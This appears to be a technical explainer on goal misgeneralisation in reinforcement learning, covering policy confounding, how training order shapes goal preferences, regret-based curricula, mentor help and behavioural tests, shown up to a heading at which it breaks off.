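Suau and colleagues produced this failure in a small grid called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only on the starting square, then travels to the far end, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. It earns 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, loses 1 for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 for each step. The agent's input includes its recent observations, so it can remember the colour.

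With practice, the agent settles on the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. It can then forget the signal's colour and infer it from the route it is on, since it takes the upper route only after green.

To test for this habit, the researchers put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze to make the agent slip from one route to the other. The ice only forced agents onto paths they could have taken in training, and an agent that remembered the signal could still pick the correct goal. The agents' average return on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they committed to their two routes, although they still did well on the original maze.

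The researchers ran a second test to check that the agents had stopped using the signal. On each square, they gave the network the same recent observations twice, changing only the signal's colour, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. At the start of training, the signal made almost no difference on any square. After 10,000 steps, it made a large difference at the far end of the upper route, where the agent chooses a goal. By 100,000 steps, it made no difference there and mattered only where the agent starts. Further training had made the agent less robust, because it had learned to use the signal when choosing a goal and then stopped.

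### Knowing enough for one policy

Suau and colleagues define the problem in terms of the agent's representation, Φ, which keeps some features of the agent's situation s and drops the rest. A representation is Markov if the features it keeps are enough to predict the reward and what happens next, in any situation and for any action. In the Frozen T-Maze, the signal and the current location are enough. A representation is π-Markov if its features are enough only in the situations that a particular policy π reaches, for the actions π takes there. Location alone becomes π-Markov once the agent has settled on its two routes.

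A representation is confounded by the policy if, for some situation and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch holds for predictions of what happens next. The left side is the reward to expect, given the features in Φ, when the agent has been following its policy. The do-operator on the right comes from causal inference. It sets those features directly and allows for every situation that shares them, including ones the policy never visits. Under the agent's usual policy, arriving at the green goal always earns 1, because the agent only goes there after a green signal. If someone placed the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward could be 1 or −1. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a policy allows an agent to drop a feature that it would need in general, the resulting representation is confounded.

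In CoinRun, the level generator created the false regularity by always putting the coin at the end. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent's own behaviour creates it. The agent's location becomes linked to the signal only because the agent gets good at the task, and an agent that moved at random would find no such link. Neural networks are prone to relying on this kind of link because they learn to ignore inputs that no longer help. A lookup table with a separate entry for every situation would not merge two situations just because the agent had stopped visiting one of them.

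### Keys, diversions and borrowed bodies

Suau and colleagues built two more test environments. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key near one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other end. It cannot see whether it has the key, but in training it always has the key when it nears the door. When a test episode starts it near the door without the key, it fails. In Diversion, the agent can see everything it needs, but its best route in training stays on the top row, so it learns to ignore the input showing which row it is on. It fails when a diversion forces it onto the bottom row.

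A clock can also stand in for location, which is how Suau and colleagues explain the *Sonic* agents that relied on the on-screen timer.

A similar failure occurs in simulated robots. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) let one trained agent control a robot, then handed control to another agent trained separately on the same task. The handovers used only states from high-scoring runs, so recovery was possible. With a humanoid robot, agents trained by PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method) failed from 3.9 per cent of their own states but from 81.6 per cent of the states that other PPO agents had reached. For agents trained by another method, soft actor-critic, the corresponding failure rates were 0.9 and 38.0 per cent. A four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, had failure rates of 10 per cent or less.

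Each agent had learned to balance in a particular posture and often fell when it took over from another agent in a different posture. Suau and colleagues count this as a simple form of policy confounding, but Lan and colleagues did not test whether the agents had stopped using any particular information. The unfamiliar postures alone may explain the falls.

The agents' predicted returns partly indicated when they would fail. When one humanoid soft actor-critic agent took over from another, it predicted an average return of 103 in states where it went on to fail and 305 in states where it succeeded. The predictions varied widely in both groups, and both averages were far below the 590 it predicted in its own states, so a low prediction indicated an unfamiliar state more than certain failure.

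### Breaking the habit

One remedy is to train on a wider range of behaviour. PPO learns only from episodes its current policy has just produced, so once the policy settles, nearly all its data look alike. DQN (deep Q-network) also learns from stored experiences from many earlier policies. In Suau and colleagues' three environments, DQN agents kept doing well on the altered versions long after they had mastered the original ones. This depended on the size of the store. In the icy maze, agents did well when the store held 100,000 experiences, but their performance declined when it held only 10,000, because recent, nearly identical episodes had pushed out the older ones.

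Prioritised level replay, despite its name, does not provide this protection, because it stores levels that the agent plays again with its current policy, including its habits.

Random actions can also help. Replacing 20 per cent of a PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze, and noise helped in Diversion too. It did not help in Key2Door, probably because a few random steps rarely bring an agent to the door without the key. Lan and colleagues started some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier. This cut the failure rate of soft actor-critic agents by more than two-thirds in most settings, without reducing ordinary performance. *Explore-Go* (2024) begins each episode with a period of pure exploration, so that the agent starts learning from more varied situations. This worked in a small environment where the background colour was a misleading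 cue, but results on Procgen were mixed.

Suau (2025) found in *Breaking Habits* that the problem comes partly from how training weights each experience. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an action more likely in proportion to a score. The score can be the action's value, Q, which is the return the agent can expect after taking it. More often it is the advantage, A = Q − V, where V is the average return the agent expects given its representation of the situation.

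Suppose an agent in Key2Door keeps track only of its location and is standing next to the door. Moving right earns 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it does not. The table shows the scores for moving right under two policies, one that picks the best action half the time and one that picks it 90 per cent of the time.

| Best action chosen | Chance of having the key | Q with key | Q without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
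|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If training uses Q, every routine success strengthens the habit of moving right, and a failure without the key has a score of 0 and so does nothing to weaken it. If training uses the advantage, a routine success by the better policy barely counts, while a rare failure counts more than 150 times as much. Suau shows that this follows from rewriting the advantage as

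A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P is the probability of this exact situation and action, given what the agent keeps track of, and Q̃ is the average value of the alternatives. A combination gets less weight as it becomes more common.

With unlimited data, both scores would give the same average update. They differ in practice because a small batch may contain no visits without the key. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

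PPO agents trained on the advantage did well in both the original and altered versions of all three environments, while those trained on Q did badly in the altered ones. In the Frozen T-Maze, the advantage-trained agent also kept varying its route, so its location never became a reliable substitute for the signal.

The PPO agents in the earlier paper learned false lessons even though they had also trained on advantages. Suau's explanation is that most versions of PPO normalise the advantages in each batch, which cancels the weighting. In Key2Door, agents trained with normalisation did badly in the altered version, while agents trained without it did well. A designer could easily check whether normalisation is on, but the evidence comes from three small grids built to expose the problem, and Suau does not claim that the advantage guarantees a sound representation. The advantage also cannot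 give extra weight to an experience that never occurs.

### When early lessons last

Later training erased a useful lesson in the Frozen T-Maze, but it can also fail to erase lessons from early training. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that overfit to their first experiences and learn worse afterwards. Such an agent could not learn from the data it collected later, even though the data were good enough. Suau and colleagues suspect that policy confounding is one cause, because an agent's initial random policy creates correlations of its own. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, later research has focused more on measurable changes in the network, such as dead neurons and growing parameters.

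The order of tasks can matter as well. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Bell and Lawrence that reordering the same tasks can significantly change how much a network forgets. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) reports an experiment with the six segments of the game's first level. Agents won 94.7 per cent of the time with the segments in their original order, 89.0 per cent on average with random orders and 48.5 per cent with the order reversed. The reversed-order figure is an average over ten runs, four of which ended with win rates below 10 per cent. Rearranging the segments also changes the level the agent plays, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning order.

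These results concern how well agents learn. Brown and Young studied how training order affects what agents pursue.

### Which object does the agent want?

The agents trained in randomly generated 8 by 8 mazes, each with one goal object, such as a red cross. They received a reward of 1 for reaching it and -0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents each trained on a different object, covering every combination of four shapes and three colours. Copies of each agent then trained on a second object, one copy for each of the four shapes in red or black, which produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

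The researchers then tested each agent on pairs of objects drawn from four colours and six shapes. For each of the 276 pairs, they ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

Each object receives one score per agent, calculated in the same way as Elo ratings in chess. The predicted chance that the agent picks object A over object B is

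1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

so a lead of 200 points means a 76 per cent chance. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, the agent should pick A over C 91 per cent of the time. An agent with inconsistent preferences would break such predictions, yet the scores were right 89.73 per cent of the time. That average covers 298 agents, because Brown and Young trained another 190 with an irrelevant second object, a distractor, in some of their training mazes. It also leaves out near-ties, where the agent's preference was too weak to be worth predicting.

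Shape usually mattered more than colour, and black mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

The agents kept some preference for their earlier goal after training on a new one. One agent, trained on a blue object and then on a cross, learned to pursue crosses but still strongly favoured blue objects and objects with the same shape as the first. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

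If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and made it harder to learn the second goal's new feature. An agent trained on a red object and then on a red cross came to favour red more, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on a red cross. It could already find most of what it needed by looking for red. Swapping the order of the two goals noticeably changed the final preferences only when the goals shared a feature.

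In the training curves, return often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but some agents showed no drop because they already pursued a feature of the new goal. The absence of a drop can therefore mean that the agent is still following its old preference.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences without training the agent or looking inside its network. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list, w, of ten numbers called latent variables, one for each colour and shape in the study. It then simulates how these numbers would change during training.

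For an object whose features are marked by φ, the value and the chance that the agent reaches it when it is the only object are

v = φ · Sw

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

The matrix S sets how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to another. Each step of simulated training changes the latent variables by

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

The first term shrinks as the goal's value v rises, and learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. The constant τ allows for agents that pursue their goals imperfectly. Its fitted value, 0.698, implies a final success rate of about 81 per cent. The last term limits the change to features of the current goal and those linked to them by S. The second stage of training starts from the latent variables the first stage produced.

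A simplified case shows how this produces the observed effects. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, learning one doesn't affect the others, every value starts at 0 and τ is 1. Training then raises the values of the goal's features equally until they add up to 1.

| Training | Red | Ring | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
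| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the first stage gives red and ring 0.50 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.50, so the second stage adds only another 0.50, which red and cross share. Nothing lowers the ring's value. In a maze with both objects, a red ring would be worth 1.25 and a red cross 1.00, so the agent would favour the goal it trained on first. If the first goal had been a blue ring, all four features would have ended at 0.50 in either order.

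Real features are not equally easy to learn. If the starting values are set to zero, the fitted matrix implies that an agent trained on a red cross gets about two-thirds of the goal's value from the shape, compared with about 44 per cent for a red diamond.

To fit the method, the researchers simulated each agent's training, compared the predictions with the agent's actual choices and adjusted 57 numbers shared by all the agents: τ, a common starting value and the 55 entries of S. The table shows prediction error as KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed probabilities match exactly. For the last two columns, the researchers fitted the method on simpler kinds of training and tested it on a kind they had not used for fitting.

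| Method | Held-out training histories | One stage to two | No distractor to distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring order | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, without spillover | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Same, last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chances | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Using only the last training stage made the predictions much worse, so an agent's earlier training matters. Ignoring the order of the stages made them only slightly worse. The order effects were real but explained little of the overall variation, and Brown and Young acknowledge that their equations may not fully capture these effects.

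On the data used for fitting, the method's error was 0.151. The lowest error possible with a separate score for every object and every agent was 0.092, so the method closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between assuming equal chances and that minimum. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of clear cases. When the researchers considered only the choice between the two objects, excluding episodes where the agent reached neither, accuracy was 79.0 per cent. Some of the method's success therefore came from predicting whether the agent would go for either object.

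### From two stages to a curriculum

Brown and Young's results suggest that the early levels of an automatic curriculum could also leave an agent with preferences that the final levels do not reveal. For example, if a curriculum begins with easy mazes where the cheese is always in the corner and later moves the cheese around, an agent that started out seeking the corner might keep some attraction to the corner.

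The comparison is limited because Brown and Young changed the rewarded object once, at a fixed time, whereas a curriculum for the mouse would reward cheese throughout. In their two-stage runs without distractors, the first object also disappeared when the second stage began. The agent could no longer lose reward by pursuing it, so there was little training pressure to weaken the old preference. By contrast, a maze always has a corner, and a mouse that goes there when the cheese is elsewhere loses reward.

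In the equations for training with a distractor, the distractor's value falls in proportion to how often the agent goes to it instead of the goal. Levels that separate the corner from the cheese should therefore weaken the mouse's attraction to the corner, but only while the mouse still goes there. Brown and Young did not test this on a curriculum.

Unlike two fixed stages, an adaptive curriculum also reacts to the agent. A preference for the corner changes the mouse's results, which change the levels the teacher selects. The teacher may also bring back old levels at any time. The study used one network design, one training algorithm and one random seed for each training history. Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might weaken the early preferences.

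A designer could test for order effects by recording every level that a curriculum selects and training new agents on the same levels in a shuffled order. The original and new agents would then take the same pairwise preference tests, with several random seeds for each group. If the two groups' preferences differed consistently, the order would be the cause, because the levels were the same. If both groups favoured the corner, the designer would need to change the mix of levels.

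## Does training on high-regret levels prevent wrong goals?

A mouse that goes to an empty corner has high regret, because a better policy would have found the cheese. A teacher that selects for high regret should therefore keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to seek it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this works under ideal conditions, then tested it with existing training methods. Those methods corrected the wrong goal in many cases where domain randomisation did not. They failed when the teacher could not find the right levels or estimated their regret inaccurately.

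### Distinguishing levels

The theory compares a true goal with a proxy goal, one level at a time. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training there gives the agent no reason to drop the proxy. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example, since the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level θ is C-distinguishing if at least one policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal on that level has

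Regret(π, θ) > C

under the true goal.

The definition uses "at least one" because a proxy goal can leave some behaviour open. If the mouse's proxy goal is to reach the corner once, it can then stay there or go on to the cheese. Both are optimal for the proxy, but a mouse that stays misses the cheese. When C is above zero, some levels are neither distinguishing nor non-distinguishing. For example, if a detour for an unneeded key adds at most 0.1 to regret, the level belongs to neither class at C = 0.5.

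Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this change a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. Returns run from 0 to 1. In the example below, α is 0.02, β is 0.95 and C is 0.5.

### Why a high average return permits the wrong goal

Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the theory treats any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best as a possible result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and earns a true return there more than βC below the best possible. With ε = 0.02, the shortfall is more than 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

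The proof constructs the policy. On every non-distinguishing level, the policy acts optimally for the proxy goal, which is also optimal for the true goal, so it loses nothing. On every distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than C. The loss on any level is at most 1, so the average loss in training is at most α × 1 = 0.02, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, the policy loses more than 0.5 on 95 per cent of levels.

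This shows only that training may produce such a policy. It also suggests why a larger share of distinguishing levels helps. If those levels make up at least 4 per cent of training, a policy that loses more than 0.5 on each of them loses more than 0.02 on average, so it no longer counts as nearly optimal.

### Why minimax regret rules it out

Suppose instead that training minimises the agent's largest expected regret over all possible mixes of levels, again to within ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every policy this could produce has a deployment shortfall of at most ε, or 0.02 in the example.

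The proof starts from the fact that the deployment mix is one the teacher could have chosen, so the agent's regret there cannot exceed its largest regret on any such mix. That largest regret is within ε of the smallest any policy could achieve, which is zero because the theory assumes the agent can see the whole level, so one policy can act optimally on every level. Regret in deployment is therefore at most ε. This bound does not depend on the shares α and β, so it holds however rare the distinguishing levels are in the original training mix.

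The two results use the same tolerance, but 0.02 is a much stricter standard in the second. An agent that gets lost in one maze out of a thousand has an average regret of only 0.001, but its largest regret is close to 1. The guarantee therefore depends on whether a training method can get near the minimax optimum, which the theory does not establish. If the teacher finds mixes only within δ of the highest regret, the limit on the shortfall becomes ε + δ.

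The limit also loosens when the agent cannot see everything, rising to ε + g, where g is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the regret that no policy could avoid on the deployment mix. In the identical-looking T-mazes, the worst-case regret cannot fall below 1. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes that a good policy could always solve, g is 1 and the limit on the shortfall is 1.02, although an agent could lose at most 0.9 there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest addressing this with the refinement by Beukman and colleagues, which keeps reducing regret on the remaining levels.

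Choosing the levels with the lowest return does not offer the same protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a return-minimising teacher in two of their environments, and the agents performed badly even on non-distinguishing levels. For most training mixes in the corner maze, about 80 per cent of the teacher's stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of random mazes with the cheese in the corner.

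### Three gridworlds

The main experiments used three environments on a 13 by 13 grid with randomly placed walls. Each environment had one generator for non-distinguishing levels and another that produced mostly distinguishing levels. The researchers mixed the two, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents using only the first generator or only the second. They tested every agent on 256 levels from the second generator.

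| Environment | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Keys and Chests is a grid version of the earlier game, with a reward of 1 for each chest opened.

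The researchers compared domain randomisation with robust level replay and ACCEL, each with a store of 4,096 levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not separate the cheese from the corner or the dish.

Each regret-based method ran with two estimates of regret. The practical estimate, max-latest, is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level minus its latest average return on that level. The other, oracle-latest, replaces the highest achieved return with the true maximum, which a program calculates. For a maze, the program finds the shortest path to the cheese, and for Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Few real tasks allow such a calculation, so oracle-latest serves to show what better estimates could achieve.

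Regret-based methods generally needed a much smaller share of distinguishing levels than domain randomisation did to prevent wrong goals. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced cheese-seeking agents when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some still did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact maximum returns was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000. The training records support the explanation, because in nearly every setting the teacher chose distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix.

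The agents that failed were still competent. They did well on non-distinguishing levels, and on distinguishing levels they scored highly when the researchers counted visits to the corner or the dish instead of the cheese.

Extra computing time does not seem to explain the advantage either. Regret-based training took about twice as long, because the agent also had to play levels just to score them. But training agents by domain randomisation in Cheese on a Dish for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million helped only slightly. At a share of 1 in 1,000, the agents gradually stopped going for the dish. At lower shares, they still did worse than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

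The 1 per cent threshold for the dish depends on how the dish appears in the agent's input, which is a stack of grids. The researchers marked the dish on six grids and the cheese on one, to make the dish easier to learn. With the dish on only one grid, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Marking the dish on more grids made domain randomisation much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents but had little effect on the regret-based methods. These results therefore don't establish 1 per cent or 10 per cent as a safe share for other tasks.

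### A map of where the agent succeeds

An average over random test levels can hide a region where the agent still fails. For Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore built 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was. They ran an agent in each maze and coloured each square of a map by the agent's average return when the cheese was on that square.

The area where agents succeeded generally grew as distinguishing levels became more common in training and as the training method became more advanced. Some maps had blind spots, which are cheese positions where an otherwise successful agent did badly. Each map shows one agent in one layout, so a blind spot may be specific to that training run. Still, an agent with a blind spot has high regret there, so it has not reached the minimax optimum, and a designer looking only at its average return might miss the problem.

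### When the teacher cannot find the right levels

Robust replay can only choose from levels the generator has produced. If 1 in 100,000 random levels is a distinguishing one, only about one in 400 batches of 256 levels will contain any. As distinguishing levels became rarer, they also made up a smaller share of the levels the teacher chose, and below some threshold robust replay produced agents with the wrong goal.

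ACCEL does better with rare levels because it can copy them. Once it has found one maze with the cheese away from the corner, it can fill its store with variations. But if its edits never move the cheese, it still has to find that first maze by chance.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by changing the edits. One version placed the cheese again at the end of each edit, using the original probabilities, and did worse than the main version. When distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of the original training mix, 99 out of 100 edited copies of a useful maze had the cheese back in the corner. Another version could move the cheese anywhere, and it prevented the wrong goal even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. The designer had to write an edit that moved the cheese, but did not have to tell the teacher which mazes mattered.

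### When the teacher misjudges regret

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. High returns are hard to reach by luck when there are only three chests, so the best return so far can be well below the true maximum. Suppose an agent spends most of each episode collecting keys, usually opens one chest, and has never opened more. Max-latest estimates its regret at about 0, although its true regret is about 2. The teacher then skips the level that would correct the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL was harmed more than robust replay because its edits let it follow the faulty estimates further. ACCEL did well with exact maximum returns, which suggests the estimates were the problem.

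A curriculum based on learnability can also neglect useful levels. If a corner-seeking mouse reaches the cheese by chance in 1 attempt out of 50 in a maze, its regret is about 0.98, but the maze's learnability is only about 0.02. A maze the mouse solves 95 per cent of the time has a learnability of 0.0475, so the curriculum would favour that one. Such a curriculum might still prevent a wrong goal from forming, since an untrained mouse wanders and finds the cheese more often than a corner-seeking one, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that learnability had not been studied for this purpose.

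Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a regret estimate that uses the agent's value function at every step of an attempt and does not depend on a past success. Suppose a mouse starts with a predicted return of 0.5, reaches a junction where the prediction is 0.9, then takes a wrong turn. If the predictions are correct, the maze has no randomness and we ignore discounting, some policy must have an expected return of at least 0.9 from the start, so the mouse's regret is at least 0.4. The full method, Maximised Negative Advantage, averages such comparisons over the whole attempt. It found harder levels than the usual estimates did and improved results across the curriculum methods tested.

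Predictions can also be too high on impossible levels, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This could discard the levels that a mouse with the wrong goal needs, because a solvable maze where it always goes to the corner instead of the cheese would also score zero. In a maze, a designer can avoid the problem by checking for a path to the cheese. If no such check exists, a second agent trained separately might solve some of the levels that the first never has.

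### Can the generator make these levels?

The minimax guarantee covers only the levels that the teacher can choose. The generator has to be able to vary whatever distinguishes the proxy goal from the true goal, although the designer does not need to know the proxy goal in advance.

A generator that can move an object only a little may still be useful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents on distinguishing levels in which the cheese stayed within a small square region around the corner, then tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Some regret-based agents learned to find it throughout the maze, whereas agents trained with domain randomisation did badly for every size of region. These results come from one simple environment.

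### Is the reward right on them?

The theory assumes that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, and this assumption matters more under regret-based training. Suppose a bug in 1 maze out of 1,000 rewards the mouse for reaching the dish instead of the cheese. Under domain randomisation, a cheese-seeking mouse loses only 0.001 on average by ignoring the bug. But its regret on the faulty maze, calculated from the faulty reward, is close to 1, so a regret-maximising teacher will keep choosing that maze. The mouse may then learn to go to the dish, at least in mazes that look like the faulty one.

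The teacher cannot distinguish a mouse that pursues the wrong goal from one that pursues the right goal but is given the wrong reward, because both have high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain on rare levels instead of relying completely on the reward.

They are still hopeful that the approach will improve as AI systems do, because a more capable teacher should be better at finding or building rare high-regret levels. A better teacher would also be better at finding mistakes in the reward, so the reward would need more checking as the search improved.

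### Asking an expert

If nobody can produce distinguishing levels before deployment, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent had trained with the coin at the far right and then played 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. When it asked for help, an expert agent trained with randomly placed coins chose its next action.

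In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. It collected more coins than when it never asked, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking equally often but at random moments worked significantly better. An anomaly detector, which flags inputs unlike those seen in training, did about as well as random asking.

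Trinh and colleagues showed that much better timing was possible by training a second policy on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over, which would not be an option in real deployment. When this policy could see the screen, it called the expert in 11.4 per cent of steps with the coin visible and never otherwise. When it could see only the original agent's internal features, it ignored the coin and called the expert near ledges. This suggests that the agent had never learned to represent the coin clearly, so its own uncertainty could hardly indicate that the coin had moved.

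In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 23 methods in 19 environments and let the agent take back control after receiving help. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best achievable policy. To choose a method before deployment, they simulated deployment with the trained agent as the expert and a weaker version, trained on fewer tasks, as the agent that needed help.

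Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, both the rate of asking and the regret can fall towards zero, provided the agent asks before it makes a mistake.

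### Feedback from a language model

A language model could help when levels are available but a reliable reward is not. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained a mouse agent with the cheese near the upper right corner. They paused training two-thirds of the way through and gave examples of the mouse's behaviour to GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In 80 per cent of queries, the model's response included the possibility that the mouse could be learning to go to the cheese's usual location instead of seeking the cheese. The responses also listed other possible problems, and the researchers chose to act on this one.

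The researchers then ran the mouse without reward in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and asked GPT-4 Turbo which attempt was better in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it in place of the original reward for the rest of training, which returned to the original mazes. They repeated this for ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training. The learned reward improved performance with the cheese anywhere for seven sizes and matched the original reward for the other three.

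The judge's feedback did not help when the cheese was always in the corner. The mouse had returned to mazes where seeking the cheese and seeking the corner were the same behaviour, so even a perfect judge could not have rewarded one over the other. The feedback can replace a missing reward, but the mouse still has to train on levels that separate the two goals. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also made mistakes. It correctly identified whether a given path reached the cheese 77 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. It was much better at judging paths than at finding them, and could solve only 10 per cent of the mazes itself.

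### Keeping several candidate goals

Another approach is to accept that the training data fit more than one goal. Armstrong and colleagues let a CoinRun agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these levels with the original training data and produced two possible reward functions, in effect one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level.

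An agent trained to maximise the average of the two reward functions collected the coin in 65.42 per cent of levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent. The researchers also showed a person one high-scoring image for each reward function and asked which was correct. An agent trained on the chosen function collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, and would turn back for a coin it had passed. ACE is proprietary, so others can't easily examine how it found the right pair of goals or predict whether it would do so in a task with many plausible goals.

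The same idea can guide what an agent asks for when it learns its goal from demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that measures how much each relevant feature varies across a person's demonstrations. The robot uses this to infer which features the demonstrations leave unclear, then asks for more demonstrations that target them. The assistant that booked Alice's flights could similarly have asked her to choose between a day flight and a night flight, both non-stop.

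### Using the stored levels as an audit list

Even when the store of high-regret levels does not correct the agent, it shows where the agent may be doing something wrong. A designer can start by comparing how often each feature appears in the store and in the generator's ordinary output. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of random mazes but 40 per cent of stored ones, its position is worth investigating.

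The next step is to watch the agent on the highest-ranked levels. High regret may mean that a level is hard, that the agent has the wrong goal or that the reward is faulty. A mouse that wanders and gets stuck probably lacks skill, whereas one that goes straight to the empty corner probably has the wrong goal. If it goes straight to the cheese and the level still has high regret, the designer should check the reward. If a program can solve the levels exactly, it should recalculate their regret before anyone reviews them.

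The designer should save copies of the store throughout training. As the mouse learns to find the cheese in a group of mazes, the regret on those mazes falls and other levels replace them, so the final store may contain no evidence of an earlier problem. The saved levels also make a good test set for later versions of the agent, provided those versions have not trained on them.

A designer can also make an audit list for an agent trained by domain randomisation. The designer stops training the agent, runs it on many generated levels and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. A short list is weak evidence of safety because it omits any level the generator never produced and may omit solvable levels on which the agent has never succeeded. The designer can add some of these missing levels by hand, starting with solvable ones the agent always fails.

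## Which changed environments reveal what an agent relies on?

A behavioural test puts a trained agent in a chosen environment and records what it does. The tester does not need access to the network, but the test can expose a false regularity only if the environment breaks it. A mouse that has learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese looks perfect in any maze with the cheese in the corner, and testing more of these mazes will not reveal the error. The tester's main decision is therefore what to change in the environment.

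### From new levels to matched pairs

The weakest test uses new levels from the same generator. It measures the generalisation gap, so it detects when an agent has memorised its training levels. But whatever the generator held constant in training stays constant in the test.

Hand-designed levels, such as the plain four-room layout where an agent trained on scattered obstacles failed, can change those constants. But they usually differ from the training levels in several ways at once, so a failure doesn't show which difference caused it.

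To find the cause, a tester can change one factor and generate everything else as before, as researchers did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. Testers can repeat this for every cheese position to map where a mouse succeeds, and can similarly vary colours and shapes in pairwise preference tests.

A counterfactual test runs the agent on each level twice, with only one feature changed. Suppose a mouse succeeds in 90 of 100 mazes, and in 79 of the same mazes after the tester moves the cheese. If these were two unrelated sets of mazes, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 30 times. But suppose the mouse went from success to failure in 12 mazes and from failure to success in only 1. If moving the cheese made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 300 times. Pairing gives stronger evidence from the same number of attempts because it removes the variation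 between mazes.

The tester also has to check that nothing else important changed. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) sorts changes by what they alter. A distortion, such as blurring part of the screen, changes the pixels but not the state of the game. A semantics-preserving change, such as mirroring the scene, alters the state but keeps the concept under test. A "fat-hand" change accidentally alters something else that matters. Moving the cheese can easily be a fat-hand change, because the new position may be further from the mouse. The tester can avoid this by choosing a position whose shortest path from the mouse is just as long.

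### Scoring two goals at once

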